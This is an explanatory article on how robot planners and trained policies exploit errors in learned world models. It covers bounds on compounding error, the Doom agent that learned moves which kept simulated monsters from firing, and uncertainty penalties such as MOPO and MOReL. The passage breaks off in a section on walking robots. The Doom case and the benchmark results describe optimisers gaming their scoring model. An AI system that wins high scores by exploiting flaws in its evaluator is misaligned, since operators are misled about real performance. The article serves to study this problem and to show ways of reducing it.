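# How robot planners and policies exploit errors in learned world models, and what this means for industrial use

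## How searching a learned model finds its errors

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen to a robot and its surroundings after the robot acts. It takes in the present situation, usually as a camera image, together with a sequence of possible actions, and it returns the situations that should follow. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey of the field, write such a model as a probability distribution:

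p(next H states | present state, next H actions, instruction)

H is the horizon, the number of steps predicted ahead, and the instruction is an optional sentence such as "put the cup on the shelf". The network is called a video world model if the predicted states are video frames, or a latent world model if they are compressed features of the scene.

A world model's predictions have to change in the right way when the actions change, because its purpose is to compare actions before the robot takes any of them. Generating a plausible video of the future is not enough. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also separates world models from policies and reward models, which often accompany them but do not predict how the scene will change. A policy, here a neural network, maps what the robot observes to its next action. A reward model is trained to assess whether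 the task succeeded.

Physical trials are slow, someone has to reset the scene after each one, and some mistakes break things. A world model replaces these trials with computation, and roboticists use it in four ways.

Developers can use a learned world model to train a policy or to search for a plan at run time. In training, the policy acts, the model predicts the next frames, and a judge scores the outcome. Reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A sequence of actions and predicted observations produced this way, without a real robot, is called an imagined rollout. At run time, a planner proposes many action sequences, the model predicts where each one leads, and the robot carries out the sequence with the best prediction, often only its first few actions before planning again. VLA-Reasoner,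 one of the systems that Wang and colleagues describe, searches by growing a tree of candidate moves.

World models also generate training data. DreamGen produces videos of robots at work and infers which actions would have led from each frame to the next, so that a policy can learn from synthetic demonstrations. World models are used to test policies too. WorldGym runs a trained policy inside a world model, and a model that reads images and text scores the results before the policy runs on a real robot.

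When a developer tests one finished policy in a learned model, the model's errors can make the policy look better or worse than it is. But when a developer trains a policy or runs a planner, a procedure searches thousands or millions of possible behaviours and keeps whichever the model scores highest. Because it selects only by score, it can keep a behaviour that is good or one that the model wrongly scores highly.

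### What counts as exploitation

This is called model exploitation. Optimisation raises predicted success by using the model's errors instead of doing the task better. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing world models, treats it as the central weakness of model-based reinforcement learning, which learns a model first and derives behaviour from it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable on a pair of policies if one policy earns more than the other in reality but less in the model. Unlike ordinary prediction error, exploitability depends on how the model ranks policies. Overrating every policy by the same large amount does no harm because the best policy still ranks first, but a model with a small average error can still rank a bad policy first.

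The paper proves that such reversals exist for every imperfect model, as long as any small change to a permitted policy's action probabilities gives another permitted policy. The exceptions are a model that ranks all policies correctly despite its errors, and a world or model in which all policies earn the same. The proof compares the direction of adjustment that raises the real return fastest at each policy with the direction that raises the imagined return fastest. Unless the two directions coincide everywhere, some small step improves one return and worsens the other, and the policies at either end of that step are a reversed pair. Reversals still occur when only nearly optimal policies are kept.

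The theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because it covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions and counts even tiny reversals. It doesn't establish how much a reversal hurts performance or how likely a search is to find one.

### One good plan and a hundred bad ones

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a planner has to choose how a robot should lift a box. One plan resembles the training data. Its true value is 0.8, and the model's estimate of it has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A hundred other plans resemble nothing in the data. Each has a true value of 0.2, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The model's errors average zero for every plan.

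Take one unfamiliar plan at random and the chance that it outscores the familiar plan is about one in forty. Nobody would worry about that. But the planner takes the highest score of the whole hundred. The expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.51, which is half the expected distance between the highest and lowest draw that Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, tabulates. So the best-looking unfamiliar plan scores, on average,

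0.2 + 0.3 × 2.51 ≈ 0.95

and it beats the good plan. If the planner faced this choice many times over, with fresh errors each time, it would pick an unfamiliar plan about seven times in eight. The robot would then carry out something worth 0.2.

Decision analysts know a general version of this problem. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that selecting the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their 2007 correction puts the expected disappointment at 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options, but only 0.07 when the options' true values are three standard deviations apart, so the effect mostly disappears when one option is clearly best.

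The box-lifting planner fails to choose the best plan, even though that plan is fairly clearly better than the rest, for two reasons. The good plan has a hundred rivals instead of two, and the model's predictions are far less accurate for the rivals than for the good plan. If every plan had the small error of 0.05, the best unfamiliar one would score about 0.33 and the good plan would win practically every time. Picking the highest score therefore favours the plans that the model predicts least accurately.

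More search makes the exploitation of model errors worse. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives the expected maxima for the larger numbers of samples.

| Unfamiliar plans searched | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Best imagined score | Gap to the true value of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
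| 100 | 2.51 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.36 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.66 | 1.46 |

With ten unfamiliar plans the good plan usually survives. The average best score passes 0.8 at around 27 plans. After that the growth is slow, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number searched, so that going from 100 plans to 10,000 adds only 0.4. But everything it adds is illusion, since the unfamiliar plan with the best score is still worth only 0.2, however many the planner searched. (If the score were a probability of success it could not pass 1. The bad plans would then crowd together just under the ceiling, which is no better.)

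With real models, the gap can be smaller or larger than in this example. Nearly identical plans share nearly the same error, so 10,000 candidates may amount to a few hundred independent ones, which shrinks the gap. But planners and training algorithms seldom draw candidates at random. They take a promising one and vary it in whichever direction raises the score, which leads them to errors that random draws might have missed. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the search, and has to be tested by experiment. The arithmetic suggests subtracting a penalty from the score where the model is unsure.

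### How errors grow over a rollout

The model predicts a plan's outcome one step at a time, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. If it places a gripper two millimetres too far left at step one, it predicts step two from the wrong position. Researchers call this compounding error.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a way to calculate how a model's errors build up over time. If the model puts at most a share δ of its probability on the wrong next states at each step, then after t steps the real and imagined distributions over states still overlap by at least (1 − δ) to the power t. With δ at one per cent, the guaranteed overlap is 61 per cent after 50 steps, 37 per cent after 100 and less than one per cent after 500. These are worst cases, and a model whose errors cancel will do better.

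The standard bound on what this does to a policy's return is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + γδ / (1 − γ)²

V is the policy's real return, the total discounted reward it can expect from a given starting state. V̂ is the return of the same policy inside the model. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. 1 / (1 − γ) acts as an effective horizon, which is ten steps for a γ of 0.9 and a hundred for 0.99. ε is the largest error in the predicted reward for a single step, and δ is the share of misplaced probability defined earlier. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed the effective horizon.

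Errors about reward grow in proportion to the horizon, but errors about states grow with its square, because a longer task has more steps at which the model can predict the wrong state, and each wrong prediction can affect more of the steps that follow.

Suppose the model predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces one per cent of probability at each step. At an effective horizon of ten steps, the bound limits the error in the imagined return to 0.9 out of a possible 10, which is tolerable. At a hundred steps, the limit is 99 out of a possible 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

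Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof overcounts. It lets the model misplace a fresh one per cent at every step, even after it has misplaced everything there is. Their corrected bound is

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

and it gives 0.83 and about 50 in the same two cases. Under these assumptions nobody can improve on it, because they construct a case that reaches it exactly. Translated to a robot, the case looks like this. A gripper earns one point for every step in which it holds a part. The real gripper has a one per cent chance per step of dropping the part for good. In the model the part never falls. The model predicts a return of 100 and the robot collects about 50, from an error that would be hard to notice in any single predicted frame.

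If a robot follows the policy that scores highest in the model, its return falls short of the best achievable by at most twice the bound, since the model may underestimate the best policy's return by the full bound and overestimate the chosen policy's by the same amount. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns the same mathematics into a rule of thumb. An effective horizon below the square root of s / δ rules out any reversal in which one policy beats another by more than s points of return in the model but loses to it by more than s points in reality. With one per cent of probability misplaced (δ = 0.01) and a tolerance of one point (s = 1), that allows ten steps. A hundred steps would need a model a hundred times more accurate. The rule is cautious, and actual reversals can be much smaller.

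All of this assumes that δ holds for every state and action, including those no robot has recorded, but a developer can measure the model's error only on recorded data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, attributes the exploitation problem to training the model on the states in the data and then querying it at the states the new policy visits.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, wrote the mismatch into the bound:

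real return ≥ imagined return − 2γr(m + 2p) / (1 − γ)² − 4rp / (1 − γ)

Here r is the largest possible reward, m is the model's error on data collected by the old policy, and p measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones. Even if the model has no error on that data, so that m is zero, the guarantee weakens as p grows, and training makes p grow. Janner and colleagues checked this by fitting a model to one policy's data and then improving the policy without refitting the model. The model's error rose as the new policy moved further from the old one, but it rose more slowly when the model had been trained on more data. The formula leaves out this effect of more data, so it is more pessimistic than necessary.

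### The Doom agent that stopped the monsters from firing

By the 1990s, engineers had encountered controllers that exploited faulty simulations, and they used terms such as "model bias" for the problem. The term "model exploitation" became common later, partly through *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The paper's networks are tiny by 2026 standards and its task is a video game, but the failure it shows is unusually easy to picture.

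The game was a scenario from a version of the first-person shooter Doom built for AI research. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it stays alive, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 consecutive games exceeds 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber built the system from three parts. A vision network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. A memory network, with about 1.7 million parameters, predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die in the next frame. A controller with 1,088 parameters chose the moves. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the vision and memory networks on the recordings. They then trained the controller entirely on the memory network's predictions, using an evolutionary method that tries many parameter settings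 and builds new ones from those that kept the agent alive longest.

The memory network had learned much about how Doom works. In its simulation, walls stopped the agent, and several fireballs at once stayed on course. But the network could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room. In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it. These movements do not have either effect in the real game.

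Training the model on random play contributed to this, because random play includes little of what a skilled dodger does, and the controller could reach states where the model's predictions were wrong. The design also contributed, because the controller received the memory network's internal state as an input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. Evolution could therefore select for moves that pushed the internal state toward values that raised the controller's score in the model.

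Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by making the imagined game more random. The memory network outputs a mixture of several bell curves, where one curve might represent a monster that fires and another a monster that waits, and the program draws the next state from this mixture. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At low temperature the program almost always draws the most likely outcome, and raising the temperature makes other outcomes more common. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and played 100 real games for each. The figures after the ± sign show the spread between games.

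| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent almost never dies in the learned model, but in the real game it does slightly worse than random moves. With so little randomness, the model never samples from the curve in which a monster fires, so no fireballs appear whatever the agent does. The agent can therefore survive without any clever trick, and its controller never learns to dodge. A developer who chose the temperature with the highest score in the learned model would have chosen the one with the lowest real score of the five.

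At a temperature of 1.15, fireballs do appear in the imagined game, and they swerve. Tricks that depend on precise control of the memory network's internal state tend to fail, because the next random draw changes that state, but dodging fireballs still works. The imagined game is now harder than the real one, so the policy scores higher in the real game.

Too much randomness makes the agent less skilled. At high temperatures it sometimes dies in the learned model for no visible reason, so its survival depends less on its moves and training gets a weaker signal. At a temperature of 1.30, the real score drops to 753, barely over the pass mark. The spread between games also drops, from 556 to 139, and some operators would prefer these lower but more consistent scores.

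Raising the temperature makes the whole imagined game harder, including the parts that the memory network predicts well. The imagined scores also can't be used to choose the temperature. Choosing 1.15 required playing 100 real games at each setting, which is easy in Doom but would be expensive on a robot arm.

A year later Janner and colleagues found a case in which exploitation hardly showed up. Their method uses the model to predict only a few steps from a state the agent has actually visited, rather than a whole episode. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, their best schedule lengthened these rollouts from one step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, although the model was still reasonably accurate at that length, and at 500 steps its predictions were too poor to learn from. With the short rollouts, predicted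 and real returns rose and fell together. Across their test tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would lead to overestimates.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a similar result for a planner. On a simulated two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright, predicted and actual returns differed little across three training runs with ten test episodes each. According to the paper, this is probably because the planner uses a short horizon and replans at every step, so the robot never follows a mistaken prediction for long.

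Both results come from simulated bodies with a few joints, which are much easier to model than camera images of a cluttered table. A short horizon also limits the planner. Looking only 15 steps ahead, it cannot determine whether it is on the way to a goal 100 steps away unless it also has a learned estimate of the value of the remaining 85 steps, and that estimate can be wrong too.

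## Subtracting a penalty where the model is unsure

Short rollouts keep a search close to states the robot has visited, but they also limit how far ahead it can plan. Another remedy is to lower the score of any plan that relies on predictions for which the model has little data. Researchers call this pessimism, which means valuing an action by a low estimate of its outcome instead of an average one where the model is unsure.

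### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the planner in the box-lifting example knows the standard deviation of each estimate and subtracts it from the score. The familiar plan drops from 0.8 to 0.75, and the highest-scoring of the hundred unfamiliar plans drops from 0.95 to 0.65. The familiar plan now usually wins, though in about 22 per cent of choices some unfamiliar plan is still overestimated by enough to beat it, down from seven in eight without the penalty.

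The same penalty of one standard deviation fails if the planner searches 10,000 unfamiliar plans. The highest-scoring of these plans gets 1.36 before the penalty and 1.06 after it, so the planner picks it over the familiar plan, which scores 0.75 after the penalty. Subtracting three standard deviations instead gives the familiar plan 0.65 and the unfamiliar one 0.46, so the planner picks the familiar plan. With this larger penalty, it chooses wrongly only about 4 per cent of the time.

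| Unfamiliar plans searched | Best unfamiliar score after a penalty of 1 s.d. (familiar plan: 0.75) | Best unfamiliar score after a penalty of 3 s.d. (familiar plan: 0.65) | Penalty at which the two plans tie, in s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.06 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.76 | 3.4 |

So the penalty has to grow with the strength of the search. The required penalty grows slowly, but an engineer who tunes it for 10,000 plans has to tune it again after moving the planner to a computer a hundred times faster.

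All of this assumes that the planner knows how large its errors are. If it estimated the unfamiliar plans' errors at half their real size, a penalty of three estimated standard deviations would remove only 0.45, and the best of 10,000 would win again with a score of about 0.9. The hard part of using a penalty is estimating the uncertainty, because a real planner has to do so from the same data that trained the model.

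### MOPO: a lower reward for doubtful steps

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, built such a penalty into the training of policies. They worked on offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and the robot collects nothing new until training ends. Model errors do more harm in this setting because no fresh trial corrects them. MOPO keeps the short rollouts of Janner and colleagues' method and changes the reward at each imagined step:

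penalised reward = r − λu

Here r is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets how much the error counts.

The justification starts by comparing two runs of the same policy. One takes j steps in the model and then continues in the real world, and the other takes one more step in the model before switching. The runs differ in a single transition, so their returns differ only by the gap in real-world value between the state the model predicts and the state that would really follow. Summing these gaps over all steps gives the exact difference between imagined and real return.

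Nobody can compute the gaps directly, because they depend on real values. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed the effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ). A transition that misplaces a share δ of its probability can then cost at most γδ / (1 − γ). If u is at least as large as δ for every state and action, and λ equals γ / (1 − γ), it follows that

real return ≥ imagined return with the penalised reward

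This is the simulation lemma with the error counted separately for each state and action, instead of assumed to be at its worst everywhere. A policy loses more the more often it visits states and actions where the model is inaccurate.

Yu and colleagues also show that the resulting policy's real return is at least that of any other policy π, minus 2λ times the total discounted u that π collects inside the model. The factor is 2 because the model may underestimate π's return by up to λ times that total, and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. The policy that recorded the data should collect very little u, so the trained policy should never perform much worse than it.

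The theoretical penalty is very harsh, though. With γ at 0.99, λ is 99, so if the model misplaces one per cent of probability, the penalty is 0.99 points per step, nearly everything a step can earn. Yu and colleagues therefore let the user tune λ. They also have no u that is guaranteed to be at least as large as the real error, and they acknowledge that their substitute lacks this guarantee.

Their substitute uses an ensemble, several networks trained separately on the same data. Each network predicts a bell curve for the next state and reward, and u is the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. This measures how random a network expects the outcome to be. Disagreement between the networks' average predictions is a more direct measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Networks that start from different random weights learn to make similar predictions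 where the data determine the answer, and different ones elsewhere. Yu and colleagues also tried disagreement, which did about as well on standard datasets and somewhat worse on two harder tasks. Later methods of this type typically use disagreement, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field.

The most informative experiments are the two harder tasks, which require behaviour that the recordings hardly contain. In one, the recordings show a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learning to run, and the new policy has to jump as high as it can while running. In the other, a four-legged "ant" has learned to run straight ahead and now has to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The table compares the full method with a version without the penalty, using averages over six training runs.

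| Task | Best recorded episode | Return without penalty | Return with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, jumping | 1,809 | −981 ± 5,625 | 4,017 ± 144 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,312 | 19 ± 49 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Cheetah, same task as in the data | – | 6,409 ± 429 | 6,406 ± 35 |
| Walker, same task as in the data | – | 1,421 ± 359 | 1,916 ± 611 |

On the cheetah's original task, the penalty did not change the average result but made it steadier. On the new tasks it was decisive, although the jumping result without a penalty was very unstable. Janner and colleagues' own method, which also has no penalty, reached 2,971 ± 1,262 on jumping. The penalty did not confine the policy to what it had seen, since the policies for both new tasks beat the best recorded episode. But the method failed when the task was too far from the data. The ant could still manage 45 degrees, but failed at 60 and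 90.

MOPO had mixed results on D4RL, a public collection of recorded datasets on which random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. It scored highest on all three datasets that contain a policy's whole training history. But on recordings of Hopper that combine an expert with a weaker policy, it scored 23.7, while the unpenalised method scored 56.0 and simple imitation of the recorded actions scored 111.9. The bound that should keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour evidently did not hold for the version with a makeshift u and a hand-picked λ.

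### MOReL: ending the rollout

In the same month, *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) proposed a stricter form of pessimism. It divides all combinations of state and action into known and unknown. A combination is known if the model's share of misplaced probability there is guaranteed to be at most a small α. When a policy tries an unknown combination, the model sends it to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step earns a low reward. Any planning or training method can then use this altered model.

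The practical version of MOReL trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predicted next states. Kidambi and colleagues compute this disagreement for every recorded step and set the threshold at the average plus β standard deviations, with β tuned for each dataset. A rollout that crosses the threshold ends there, with a reward well below the lowest in the data, whereas MOPO would let a robot pass through a small doubtful region if enough reward lay beyond it.

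The real return of any policy is at least its return in the altered model, minus 2γRα / (1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward and the recordings are assumed to represent the starting states correctly. That covers exploitation. The price is that the best policy may itself need unknown actions, which can add a loss of up to

2R / (1 − γ) × the expected value of γ to the power T

where T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action. With R at 1 and γ at 0.99, this loss can reach 200 points, the entire range of returns, if the best policy needs an unknown action at once. If it needs none for 100 steps the limit is 73, and for 500 steps about 1.3.

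More data of the same kind does not remove this loss unless it covers what the best policy would do. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case, every method that learns only from the recordings has a loss nearly as large. In their experiments, MOReL's ant reached a return of 3,663 from the recordings of a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 from those of a random one.

Across four simulated robots and five ways of recording data, MOReL had the best average return in 12 of 20 settings. The most useful result comes from a smaller test on Hopper, in which Kidambi and colleagues varied the threshold, expressed as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the recorded data.

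| Threshold | Return in the model | Return in the real environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1.0 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5.0 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| None | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Without a threshold, the model overstates the return by 30 per cent. With the strictest threshold, it understates the return, and the policy is even worse because rollouts end too often and too abruptly to provide much training data. The best policy comes from a threshold equal to the largest disagreement in the data. Kidambi and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when the model's return is far above the real one, as in the last row. This is sound advice, but following it requires real trials.

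### Whether disagreement tracks real errors

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared uncertainty estimates with the models' actual prediction errors. They first tested models on recordings from policies other than the one that supplied the training data. For a harder test, they trained policies without any penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed each imagined step in the true simulator to measure the prediction error.

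The ensemble's standard deviation combines disagreement between its models with the randomness they predict. On recordings from other policies, its rank correlation with the real error was 0.82 for HalfCheetah (the running cheetah) and 0.79 for Hopper, where 1 would mean that it ordered all steps correctly from least to most wrong. On steps chosen by exploitative policies, the correlation stayed at 0.79 for Hopper but fell to 0.61 for HalfCheetah. The measures that MOPO and MOReL use were slightly worse throughout. So the estimate can be least reliable on steps chosen by a search that exploits the model's errors. This makes sense, because a search that avoids flagged errors is left with the unflagged ones.

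A penalty also has to be the right size, but the linear correlations for these measures were lower, between 0.41 and 0.64. The ensemble's standard deviation was higher for a step with one of the worst five per cent of errors than for an ordinary step 91 per cent of the time. Because such bad steps are rare, however, a typical alarm based on it was still more likely to be false than true.

Lu and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimates follow the model's error more closely than distance from the data. An ensemble's predictions can agree about a state far from any recording, and they are often accurate when they do, so a pessimistic policy can still learn to jump from recordings of running. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, also report that disagreement rises with prediction error for a legged robot.

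The uncertainty estimate's ranking of inputs is more dependable than its scale. *UNIQ* (2026), which applies pessimism without a world model, treats ensemble disagreement as a reliable warning of unfamiliar inputs but rescales it, because its size depends on the task. Scale also affects the choice of λ. Lu and colleagues' automatic search found best values from 0.21 to 39 across twelve datasets, partly because the datasets called for different measures of u, whereas Yu and colleagues had tried only 1 and 5. With a much larger penalty (λ = 39) and much longer rollouts (43 steps), the method's score on the mixed expert recordings of Hopper rose from 24.9 in Lu and colleagues' own rerun to 105.8.

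### Failure with a perfect model

If model errors are what limits these methods, they should perform better with a better model and best with a perfect one. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the learned model in MOBILE, at the time the strongest method that penalises model uncertainty, with the true simulator and changed nothing else. With no model error the penalty is zero, so every method of this kind reduces to the same procedure.

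| D4RL dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

The cause is combining short rollouts with a learned value function, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a state. The network learns by bootstrapping, which means that its target for each state is the next reward plus its own estimate for the next state. Suppose rollouts start from recorded states and last five steps. Some states are then reachable only at the fifth step, so training uses the network's estimates of their value but never corrects them. The policy drifts towards those of these states whose value the network overestimates. The inflated values spread backwards to other states,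 and the estimates explode.

Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states, and their evidence for the explanation is good. Model errors would have had to produce rewards of around a hundred million to account for the exploding values, but the policy's rewards in the model stayed below 10. In a toy world with known dynamics, correcting the values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states visited, eliminated the failure. Their method, RAVL, trains an ensemble of value functions and uses the lowest estimate. It works with the true dynamics, and with a learned model it nearly matches MOBILE.

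On this account, the older penalties worked partly by accident. Models disagree more far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalizing disagreement keeps the policy away from both uncertain dynamics and edge-of-reach states. A good D4RL score is therefore weak evidence that a penalty has stopped the policy from exploiting model errors.

The finding concerns short rollouts with bootstrapped values, so it does not show that exploitation is harmless or rare. The published version of MOReL uses horizons of 400 or 500 steps and should have far fewer edge-of-reach states. A planner that adds up predicted rewards to the end of a task has no such states. The 30 per cent overstatement in MOReL's threshold test is the gap between a policy's returns in the model and in the real environment, so an inflated value network cannot explain it. Nor can it explain how the Doom agent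 exploited its model, because the agent's training used no value function. Sims and colleagues describe model error as a separate problem and note that models for the main benchmarks are unusually accurate. They say a developer can combine RAVL with a penalty on uncertain dynamics where the model is worse.

Anyone who improves a world model should retest the policy training that depends on it. The penalty shrinks as the model gets better, so other problems it was preventing can return.

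### The cost of caution

Suppose the box-lifting planner, with its penalty of three standard deviations, also considers an excellent but unfamiliar plan with a true value of 0.95. After the penalty, that plan scores 0.05 on average, against 0.65 for the familiar plan. It would need an estimate above 1.55 to be chosen. The robot never tries it and so never records the data that would reduce the uncertainty, which makes the mistake permanent if the penalty is fixed.

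Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, make this case with a choice between two slot machines. The recordings cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. In an ensemble trained on them, the networks' predictions differ about ten times as much for the other machine, so a policy trained with a large enough penalty never plays it, however well it pays. Ni and colleagues instead treat each network in the ensemble as a possible version of the world and train a policy for the best average return across all of them. Their policy has a memory, so it can try the unknown machine briefly and then settle on the better one. This trial loses little if the unknown machine is worse and leads to a large gain if it is better.

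Their method for robots, NEUBAY, has no penalty and uses rollouts that often last between 64 and 512 steps. Long rollouts help for much the same reason that short ones hurt in Sims and colleagues' experiments. In a longer rollout, the value network's estimate at the end is discounted more, so more of the total comes from predicted rewards. To keep errors from compounding over hundreds of steps, the method ends a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the largest value found in the recorded data, but it doesn't assign a low reward for ending there. The method therefore still relies on ensemble disagreement, despite being "without conservatism". When Ni and colleagues set a stricter limit, so that rollouts ended sooner, the average score on twelve D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

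They also put the penalty back in, scaled so that the average recorded step has an uncertainty of 1. The D4RL average hardly changed with λ at 0.04 or 0.2, but it dropped to 73.1 at λ = 1 and 57.4 at λ = 5. In AntMaze, where an ant must get through a maze, even the smallest penalty cut the average on the four solvable tasks from 43.2 to 5.0.

But the averages hide some datasets on which a penalty helped. On the medium Hopper recordings, a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, and on recordings of a human operating a simulated hand holding a pen, it raised the score from 20.8 to 35.9. The two datasets needed different values of λ. Ni and colleagues chose their settings by testing policies in the true environment, which is usual for these benchmarks but would require many physical trials on a robot. NEUBAY did best with poor or moderately varied recordings. On narrow recordings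 of fairly competent behaviour, it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets. A factory's logs of a machine repeating one working routine would probably be similarly narrow.

For an operator, the most important objection is that a robot arm may break something when it tries an unknown motion, whereas trying an unknown slot machine uses only one pull of the lever. Ni and colleagues accept this and advise developers to restore the penalty where safety is critical.

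Where the robot can gather new data under supervision, disagreement can also be added to the reward instead of subtracted. Liu, Peng and colleagues do this during exploration in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, so that the agent visits states the model does not yet predict well. When they train the policy, they discard imagined rollouts in which too many steps show unusually high disagreement. In a driving simulator, the method achieved a reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, the world-model method it builds on. But its crashes were more severe, with an average intensity of 3,064 compared with 2,449.

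### Where the penalty stands now

Scores from 2020 are of little use for choosing a method today. MOReL averaged 64.4 on D4RL and MOPO 36.6, but Lu and colleagues pointed out that MOReL had used a newer release of the datasets with better recordings. In Ni and colleagues' comparison, MOPO averages 70.3 across the twelve locomotion datasets, NEUBAY averages 80.1, and VIPO, a pessimistic method from 2025, has the highest average at 83.6. Pessimistic methods also have the highest average on the three other groups of tasks in that comparison, by wide margins in the mazes.

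The idea has lasted better than the original algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still gives the penalised reward and the pessimistic model as the standard ways to learn from fixed data with a world model. But developers now use the uncertainty estimate in different ways. They may subtract it from the reward, use it to end or discard a rollout, or apply pessimism to the value function instead. The best choice depends on how varied the recordings are.

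Ensembles take little compute in all these experiments because the models are small. NEUBAY trains a hundred networks in about six hours on a single graphics card, and cutting the number to five lowers its D4RL average from 80.1 to 65.9. Most developers could not train a hundred copies of a large video generator, so video world models need substitutes for ensembles that take less compute.

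## An uncertainty penalty tested on walking robots

The compute needed for an ensemble is manageable when the world model predicts only the robot's own body. Li and colleagues at ETH Zurich used an ensemble to train policies for two real walking robots, the four-legged ANYmal D with 12 joints and the humanoid Unitree G1 with 29. They later renamed their model RWM-U and retitled the paper *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*. Their method applies MOPO's penalised reward to much longer rollouts. They tried several penalty weights on the physical robots.

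### What the model predicts

For ANYmal, RWM-U predicts 45 numbers 50 times a second: how fast the body moves (3) and turns (3), the direction of gravity relative to the body (3), and the angle, speed and torque of every joint (36). For the G1, it predicts 96. It also learns to predict contacts, such as a foot or knee touching the ground. It uses no camera and doesn't predict video. An action is a set of target joint angles.

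The reward is calculated from these predictions with a formula, so no reward model is needed to score the robot's walking. The reward is highest when the predicted speed matches the commanded speed, and tilting, jerky motion and unwanted contacts lower it.

The main experiments use 6 million recorded steps, about 33 hours of robot time, from policies that follow speed commands. Much of this data came from a physics simulator. Li and colleagues write that they do without a simulator, by which they mean that they train the policy using only the recordings and the learned model.

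### From disagreement to a trained policy

A rollout starts from the last 32 recorded states and actions, which cover 0.64 seconds. A recurrent network condenses them into a running memory. From that memory, five small output networks, called heads, each predict the next state, and the model averages their predictions to get the imagined next state. It then takes this state and the policy's next action as input and repeats the process.

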